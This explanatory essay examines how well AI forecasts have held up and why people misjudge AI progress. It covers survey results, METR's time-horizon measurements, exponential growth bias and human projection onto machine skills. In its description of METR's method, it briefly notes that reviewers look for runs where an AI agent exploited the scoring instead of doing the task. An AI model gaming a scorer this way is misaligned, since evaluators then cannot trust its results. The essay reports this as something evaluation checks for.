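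The question about full automation told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked, misdescribes that question when it says full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would have explained the gap. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They note that people who got the occupations question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead people to give a later date, and the tasks question didn't include these preliminary steps.

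Forecasts also depend on the format of the answer. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave probabilities for set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* found a similar effect. A quoted figure for what AI researchers expected in 2023 could therefore be 17 years, 34 years or, if the question was about occupations, 93 years.

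None of these 50% dates has arrived, so they can't yet count as errors. But the date for AI to be able to do every task has moved earlier in each survey, by 13 years between 2022 and 2023 alone, which suggests that many researchers came to see the earlier consensus as too slow. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on Metaculus for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, fell from 50 years to about five. However, among 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the group's date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the change could be chance.

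The surveys also cover nearer milestones, with 39 tasks in 2023, from folding laundry to building a payment website. Of the 32 that also appeared in 2022, respondents moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average date came forward by one year. About 15 months had passed between the surveys, so the expected wait shrank by more than two years. Compared with 2016, however, 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Part of that shift may be an artefact rather than evidence of earlier overoptimism. Respondents give dates in the future, so a task that respondents in 2016 expected by 2020 was bound to move later in the 2023 survey, even if AI had already done it.

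Respondents in October 2023 were still giving future dates for writing simple Python code from a specification and for writing a good high-school history essay, although AI could arguably do both by then, almost a year after ChatGPT came out. It is hard to be more definite because a task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories *could* achieve it within a year by choosing to. A task can therefore become feasible before anyone has demonstrated it, and two fair judges could disagree by a year or more about when that happened.

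### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score an AI model would get on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%.

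In a comment on that article, a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. So GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems solved by any AI system by two. The forecast was too low, but "four years early" overstates a result based on a handful of programming problems.

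The next test used METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was only 18 minutes below the experts' median forecast, with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028.

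In the first LEAP survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that the predicted share of the panel choosing a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will pick a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. The institute corrected the description.

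The same critics complained that even the slow scenario, the slowest on offer, was ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can make coffee in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, so "slow" included slower outcomes. That is a reasonable defence of the question, but the answers are easy to misread because people who expected almost no progress and people who expected those robots would both have favoured "slow".

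### The 2025 survey and its overestimates

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI, asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year, on benchmarks and other measures. Most had found the survey through the publisher's newsletter or posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

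Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results. The forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (a forecast of 40% against a result of 40.7%), and on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research (1.1 against 1.13, where 1 is a human expert's level). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs (88% against 80.9%). They were too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges (62% against 82%), and on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% against 72.6%).

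The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* sums this up as "about right on benchmarks". That is fair on average, but a bit generous when the details are considered. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, then corrected that score upwards, which doubled the forecast's error. About two-thirds of the forecasters also had the advantage of answering after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Like Steinhardt in July 2022, they were forecasting just after a jump.

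Their largest proportional underestimate was of revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

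The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", and it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, but a single event at those odds is weak evidence that the forecast was too low. The forecasters gave a 60% chance to an increase in the cybersecurity rating and 65% to an increase in the autonomy rating, and both happened.

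Forecasts of public attention, by contrast, were too high. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Some who gave much higher forecasts expected job losses and safety worries to cause a surge of concern. They followed AI closely enough to fill in a forecasting survey about it, which may have made it hard for them to imagine how little most people were thinking about it.

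Some forecasters also overestimated AI capabilities, especially those who expected very fast progress. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. Relative to other forecasters, two of its staff, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, did worst on RE-Bench, and a third, Jonas Vollmer, did worst on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they expected too much. They still finished 41st, 16th and 10th out of 413, respectively. Across the whole survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

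Broad predictions about AI are harder to grade. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, was about who would have capable AI more than how fast AI would progress.

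### Questions that settle early

Many AI questions take the form "in what year will X happen?", and the results that come in first give a misleading picture. Suppose a forecaster considers 100 milestones and gives each a 50% chance of happening within ten years, with the same chance every year. Suppose also that she is perfectly calibrated. After four years,

1 − 0.5^(4/10) ≈ 0.24,

so about 24 of the milestones have happened. All 24 came before her median date. Anyone who checks only the settled questions will find 24 forecasts that were too late and none that were too early, although she got the odds exactly right. The fair test is to count all 100 and ask whether about 24 should have happened by now.

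The olympiad question in the 2022 tournament has this problem. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, and the question is among the 38 settled ones only because AI did so by 2025. If it had taken until 2032, the question would still be open and would not count in the sceptics' favour. Leaving the question out raises the average probability that superforecasters gave to the AI results from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average from 24.6% to 30%. The forecasts still look too low, but by a smaller margin.

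Checking forecasts of a record score before their deadline creates a similar bias. A record can only go up, so a forecast for December can be proved too low in May, but no one can show that it was too high until December. This applies to both LEAP results and to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, the AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that her January forecast for METR's 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. Her forecast was too low, but a mid-year list of such announcements would leave out everyone whose forecast will turn out too high.

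Steinhardt's contests and the 2025 survey avoid the problem, because every benchmark question had a fixed date and the organisers scored them all after it had passed. Their results are more mixed than the mid-year ones. Forecasts were far too low in 2022, the best forecasters made small errors in both directions in 2023, and forecasts in 2025 were split fairly evenly between too high and too low.

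### Errors by quantity predicted

Nearly all the forecasts that have resolved are about AI capability. Revenue is at best a rough measure of adoption. METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers is still the clearest case involving performance at work, and LEAP's questions about hiring and company valuations have not yet resolved.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% (Hypermind) | 50.3% | Much too low |
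| Capability: MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% (Hypermind) | 67.5% | Too low |
| Capability: altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% (Hypermind) | 66.6% | Slightly too high |
| Capability: olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened | Too low, but settled early |
| Capability: five benchmarks, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey medians | Two almost exact, two higher, one lower | Mixed |
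| Capability: LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts) | At least 33% | Too low, on 15 problems |
| Capability: 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) | 3.1 hours by May | Open, probably too low |
| Performance at work: programmers' time per task with AI, early 2025 | 38% to 39% less (experts) | 19% more | Too high |
| Adoption: revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion | Too low |
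| Public attention: Americans naming technology as the top problem, 2025 | 2% (AI Digest survey) | About 0.6% | Too high |
| Economic effect: every occupation automatable | 2098 (AI Impacts, December 2024) | Not due | Unknown, and a forecast of feasibility only |

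## Why do people misread fast-growing trends?

Since 2021, forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too low than too high. A popular explanation is that people have poor intuitions about exponential growth. Psychologists have shown this many times, but mostly with pollution figures and bank balances, and its link to AI forecasts is weaker than it seems.

### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, like a sum of money that doubles each year. *Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate how large such a quantity will become.

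The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria ran the original experiments in 1975. In one, an index of pollution multiplied by about 2.7 each year (3, 7, 20, 55, 148), and participants had to estimate its value in 1979, the tenth year of the series. The right answer was about 22,000, but ninety percent of participants gave less than half of that.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that people behaved as if the series multiplied by a constant factor that was much too small, and that extra data points didn't help. If the true factor is e^b, people used roughly e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. In the pollution series b is 1, so a β of 0.2 shrinks the yearly factor from 2.7 to 1.2. Someone starting from 148 in 1974 would then reach only about 400 in 1979.

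*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, found that presenting a falling series made people's errors considerably smaller. About a quarter of those who worked with numbers then got the right answer. The shape of the curve also matters. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, and their answers for straight-line trends were precise and largely unbiased.

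Many people seem to assume that growth follows a straight line. In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), by McKenzie and Liersch, most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years. Cordes, Foltice and Langer point out in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that a calculator fixes bad arithmetic but can't help someone who has misunderstood the problem.

### Does the bias explain AI forecasts?

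*Unaware or Unaccepting*, a University of Utah dissertation by Meikle (2018), is the most direct attempt to find out why people misread fast-growing trends. In September 2017, he asked 213 Americans when computers would be able to do various tasks. The median answer was 2020 for beating a professional at poker and 2030 for identifying types of cancer. By his count, computers had already done both, yet 7% said "never" for poker and 15% for cancer.

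These people had outdated information, but that may not have anything to do with compound growth. Someone who hadn't heard about a poker tournament in January 2017 would give the same answer. The cancer example is also weak, since it appears to rest on a television report about IBM's Watson choosing treatments, which is a different task.

Meikle's next study went against his hypothesis. If the bias delays people's forecasts, the general public should expect advanced AI later than experts do. But his 388 participants gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2040, while experts surveyed several years earlier had said 2045. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which it must convince people it is human in a typed conversation, the public said 2030 and the experts 2040. The time between the surveys makes the comparison imperfect, but the results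 don't support the idea that ordinary people are unusually slow to expect progress.

He did find that people underestimate compound growth. He asked another 455 people to guess how much a dollar would grow to in a bank account. At 10% interest for 20 years, 61% guessed too low. At 50% for 40 years, where the answer is about $11 million, everyone did. But he didn't ask them about AI, so he couldn't check whether the people who were worst at estimating compound growth also predicted the latest dates for AI.

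In one study, 802 people chose how far ahead of computers humans (or chimpanzees) were in intelligence, and how much more intelligent computers became each year. They then saw where their answers led after 50 years. For example, someone who had put humans 1,000 times ahead and growth at 50% a year would read that computers would end up about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Average agreement with these conclusions was 4.3 out of 7 for humans and 4.5 for chimpanzees. This lukewarm agreement could reflect growth bias or a sensible doubt that anything grows by 50% a year for half a century.

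Wishful thinking also had a modest effect. People rated their agreement with predictions about 2060 at 3.7 on average when the predictions came with a bad consequence, such as mass unemployment, and at 4.2 when they came with a good consequence or none.

The bias is an even less obvious explanation for the errors of the professional forecasters in the previous section. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected spending on AI training to grow far more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. They could presumably have compounded their own figures correctly. Their mistake was in the growth rate, which skill with compound interest doesn't help anyone predict.

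### Growth that runs out

The opposite mistake, as Brooks warned, is to forget that growth eventually ends. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 300-fold, from about $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion by spring 2026. Six more years at that pace would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, or 24 times the current output of the world economy.

Fast-growing trends are easy to misread when nobody knows where their limit is. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all of the things people model as exponential growth have a limited carrying capacity, and that a logistic curve may suit the long run better. This S-shaped curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential one, then slows in proportion to how much of the available room it has used up.

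A quantity that has reached 5% of its limit therefore still grows at 95% of its original rate. Real data are usually too noisy to show such a small slowdown, even though the quantity can go through only a little over four more doublings before reaching its limit.

### Why steady progress can look like a jump

Percentage scores on benchmarks mislead people even though everyone knows they can't exceed 100%. The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are zero at a score of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Suppose a model's log-odds rise by 2 every year, so that its odds multiply by about 7.4 each year.

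| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.9 | 2% | |
| 1 | −1.9 | 13% | 11 points |
| 2 | 0.1 | 53% | 40 points |
| 3 | 2.1 | 89% | 36 points |
| 4 | 4.1 | 98% | 9 points |

At the end of year 1, a forecaster who adds another 11 points will predict 24%, less than half of what happens. Newspapers announce a breakthrough in year 2 and can announce a plateau by year 4, even though the underlying rate of improvement hasn't changed.

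The choice of scale accounts for only part of the surprise at the 2022 results on MATH, because progress was uneven even when measured in log-odds. The rise from 6.9% to 50.3% was a gain of 2.6 in log-odds in less than a year, while the rise to 69.6% over the following year was a gain of only 0.8.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI, including log-odds, has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter. If he is right, claims that a model was a "big leap" or a "small step" depend partly on which chart someone used.

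### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's chart of time horizons avoids the 100% ceiling by measuring tasks in hours of human work. Its method, as set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, goes roughly like this:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The January 2026 version has 228.
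2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for times of one hour and four hours, that is two hours). For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs where it exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
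5. It plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on an axis where every doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight line. The *doubling time* is how long the line takes to rise by one doubling.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are and has little to do with how long an AI system can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

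METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time at about seven months. The update in January, by METR (2026), gives three figures, depending on where the line starts. It also puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. With a doubling time of d days, the horizon one year later should be

320 × 2^(365/d) minutes.

| Models used | Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
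|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 1,600 hours |

So three people can believe in the same exponential trend, do the arithmetic perfectly, and still disagree by a factor of nearly five after one year and more than twenty after two. The starting point is uncertain as well. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and at 131 days per doubling the difference between those two values is worth about nine months. (METR also corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so 320 minutes is better treated as an example than as the current estimate.)

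### Where the measurements stand

In May 2026 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which it estimated at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had added Opus 4.5 less than five months earlier. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 16 hours would take 311 days on the slowest of the three trend lines, 208 on the middle one and 141 on the fastest. The short gap between the two models favours the fastest line, but only slightly, because the new figure is at the edge of what METR could measure.

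Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. A model that solves most of the long tasks leaves few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to 50%. That point then lies near or beyond the end of the data, and a handful of results can move the estimate a long way. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), adds that if the time estimates for long tasks are systematically off, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

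The slope of METR's trend is more certain than the individual horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the slope stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, that could also change the doubling time, but the reanalysis did not test for this bias.

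Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR estimates the horizon of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about two years later, at 60 minutes, so a good part of the growth since 2023 was in this easier range. But the horizon also grew more than fivefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, when it was already past that range.

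People also misread a trend by assuming that it applies equally to all tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for posting METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's author notes that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software, and estimates that one model's horizon for physically making coffee is about two minutes.

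METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them from MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

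### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Now that METR is running short of tasks, some forecasters rely on the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It assumes that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve, and estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. When models approach 100% on one benchmark, forecasters can still compare them using harder ones.

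In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads overall with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software alone, however, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

The Russian press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two estimates of recent progress. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI, using its own version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that equates five points with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 130 days. This is close to METR's 131 days but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from the models METR had measured. Nobody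 can check whether five points still correspond to a doubling for time horizons beyond 16 hours.

### Will the trend bend?

People who extrapolate these trends have a good record against those who keep predicting their end. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, describes a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that METR's apparent exponential was really an S-curve about to flatten. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models that same day, and the trend continued. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to the data because it has seen no slowdown, and because tiny changes in data from only the left-hand side of an S-curve produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

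That last point also helps the sceptics, because data that can't be used to locate a ceiling can't rule one out either. The new models refuted the preprint's timing, but today's data would look the same if progress slowed two years later than the preprint claimed.

The sceptics' best argument is that a trend continues only while something drives it, and spending on chips can't multiply forever. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and less well when success is vague or takes months to show. METR's tasks are mostly ones a computer can check. They are also self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects involve working with other people.

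Extrapolators reply that AI may be starting to speed up the development of better AI, which is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't really determine at the moment how much of the speed-up came from AI.

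Naam's own objection is that the charts don't match real work. He puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's actual research tasks at about 16 minutes, 33 times shorter than an ECI-based estimate, and says it has grown far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. The horizon on real work is clearly much shorter, but its growth rate is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Those are log-odds gains of 1.0 and 1.3 over seven months. If log-odds fall by the same amount with each doubling of task length, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work went from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, or one doubling every five months. This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed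 which tasks they hand over as the models improved. Still, the calculation suggests that someone can be badly wrong about what AI can do at work today but roughly right about how fast that is changing.

For one-year forecasts, the trend has so far been a better guide than predictions that it was about to end, and the main uncertainty is which doubling time to use. Over longer periods, the main uncertainty is the shape of the curve. METR's author expects growth to become faster than exponential eventually, since a machine that could do everything people do would have no finite time horizon. But he points out that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing a single parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is very little data for estimating that parameter.

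## Why do people expect machines to have human-like patterns of skill?

Most people judge AI by seeing a system do something clever or stupid and inferring what else it can do, rather than by looking at trend lines. This works well with people, since someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add. *Human projection* is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for machines.

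### Performance and competence

In MIT Technology Review, Brooks describes how ordinary this kind of inference is. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we assume she can also tell us how to pay for the bus. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. In 2017 a program could label the photograph correctly, but it couldn't answer questions at all. Brooks calls the labelling *performance*, and the wider ability we would expect of a person who did the same thing *competence*. (In this pairing, "performance" means success at one particular task, which is different from performance at work.)

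Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, had already applied the distinction to chess. He pointed out that dozens of laptop programs ranked higher than any human ever had. Yet a program couldn't explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with worse options, and it could teach a human player only as a sparring partner.

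According to what Brooks calls his first law of AI, people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in areas that seem related, and the estimate is usually far too high. He applies the law to LLMs in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*. People who speak fluently can usually also reason and tell true statements from false ones, so users assume that a fluent machine can do the same, and then that it can do any office job.

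The law has held up only in part. Today's chatbots can answer all of Brooks's Frisbee questions. He also wrote that LLMs can't reason and can only predict likely next words. That is hard to reconcile with AI's gold-medal result at the mathematical olympiad, though people can argue about whether solving those problems counts as reasoning. Still, people who guessed from an LLM's fluency that it might become good at other things were less wrong than the law implies.

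The law also covers only overestimates, although the same habit can lead people to expect too little. Brooks himself treated programs' failure at a beginner's coding task as a sign that self-improving AI was remote, since a person who can't do a beginner's task is far from being able to do an expert's.

### Moravec's paradox

*Moravec's paradox* is the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) opens with the psychologist Steven Pinker's blunter version, "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in the 1980s that computers could play board games like an adult but couldn't see or move about as well as a one-year-old.

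The usual explanation is that seeing, balancing and grasping evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and don't notice how much work is involved. Arithmetic and chess are recent inventions that people do slowly and consciously. They feel hard, but their rules fit on a page or two, and a programmer can give them to a computer.

The mismatch also appears in software. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, mentions machines that solve college-level mathematics problems but can fail to add seven ones. Dreyfuss and Raux note that ChatGPT passed a business school's operations management course but could not count the r's in "strawberry".

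These examples show that human difficulty is an unreliable guide to machine difficulty, which is enough to lead people to misjudge what machines can do. They don't show that what is hard for people is generally easy for machines, or the reverse, because the examples are remembered for being odd. People rarely collect examples of tasks that are easy for both, such as adding 2 and 3.

### How a sensible inference goes wrong

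Suppose a teacher meets a new pupil who is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong pupils solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 70% and 10%. (These figures are invented.) The pupil solves a hard problem. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the pupil is strong is now

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.86.

The teacher can then work out how the pupil will do on other problems. The table lists the results for each thing the teacher might see first.

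| What the teacher sees | Chance the pupil is strong | Expected score, easy problems | Expected score, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 83% | 35% |
| Hard problem solved | 86% | 91% | 53% |
| Easy problem solved | 58% | 84% | 39% |
| Hard problem failed | 31% | 78% | 25% |
| Easy problem failed | 14% | 74% | 17% |

Success on a hard problem is strong evidence of ability, and success on an easy one is weak evidence. The reverse is true of failure, so failing an easy problem lowers an estimate of ability the most.

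If the pupil were instead a machine that solves 80% of problems, regardless of how hard they are for people, the teacher would misjudge it. After seeing it solve a hard problem, the teacher would expect it to solve 91% of the easy ones, which is 11 points too high, and 53% of the hard ones, which is 27 points too low. After seeing it fail an easy problem, the teacher would underestimate it on both kinds, and by 63 points on the hard ones.

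The teacher's arithmetic is correct, but the teacher wrongly assumes that one scale of difficulty fits both pupils and machines. An observer without that assumption would still learn from a single answer. If this observer thinks the machine is equally likely to solve 90% or 60% of all problems, a success raises the expected score from 75% to 78%, and a failure lowers it to 66%. These changes are the same whether people find the problem easy or hard.

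### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people reason like the teacher. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools and measured the difficulty of each as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. They gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average person. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

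Next, 222 participants predicted whether a randomly chosen person had solved various problems, and 911 predicted whether ChatGPT had. When a problem was 10 percentage points harder for people, participants' predictions fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Predictions for a person should have fallen by the full 10 points, because difficulty was defined as the share of people who failed the problem. Participants probably gave difficulty too little weight here because they had to estimate it themselves. They gave it too much weight when predicting ChatGPT, although they made some allowance for the machine by weighting difficulty about half as much as they did for a person.

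Like the teacher, they also lowered their estimates more after seeing ChatGPT fail a problem that was easy for people, and raised them more after seeing it solve one that was hard. In an interview with Zaino (2025), *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux says that people overreact both to successes on hard problems and to mistakes on easy ones.

Someone who projects human patterns of skill onto AI also draws the wrong lesson from experience. If the AI beats people at one kind of task, they conclude that it has more ability and so must beat people at the other kind as well. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that in their model such a person never settles on using AI for one kind of task and people for the other, even if that would be most profitable.

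They tested this with a game. Participants assigned 60 tasks, one at a time, to a person or an AI system and saw each result. Half the tasks were easy for people and half were hard. People solved 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more tasks of each kind. For one group, the AI had a name, appeared to type its answers and was described in the active voice. For the other, it was presented as a "black box" and described in the passive voice.

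In the group with the human-like AI, 34% chose the AI for every task, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was to use people for the easy tasks and AI for the hard ones. This was the choice of 55% of the human-like AI group and 73% of the black-box group.

These figures need some care because each group had fewer than 60 people, so 34% against 15% is about 20 people against nine. The game was also a difficult test of projection, because players could be misled by luck. If someone gave 15 of the easy tasks to people and 15 to the AI, I estimate that the AI would match or beat the people about 30% of the time, even though it was worse at them. That can't explain the difference between the two groups, since both played the same game, but it could explain many of the wrong choices in both. Giving the AI a name and a typing effect may also have made people trust it more in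 general, without changing which tasks they thought would be difficult for it.

The mistake also lowered scores only slightly. Someone who chose perfectly when to use the AI would expect 14.4 correct answers out of 20, while someone who used it for everything would expect 13.2. Never using it would have been much worse, at 10.1.

### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

The two researchers then moved from mathematics to a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. It sometimes answers the wrong question. Someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person might make the first mistake.

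Dreyfuss and Raux collected real conversations and paired those in which users had asked the same thing in different words. A separate group of parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as more reasonable. Dreyfuss and Raux showed the more reasonable answers to 451 parents and the less reasonable ones to 454.
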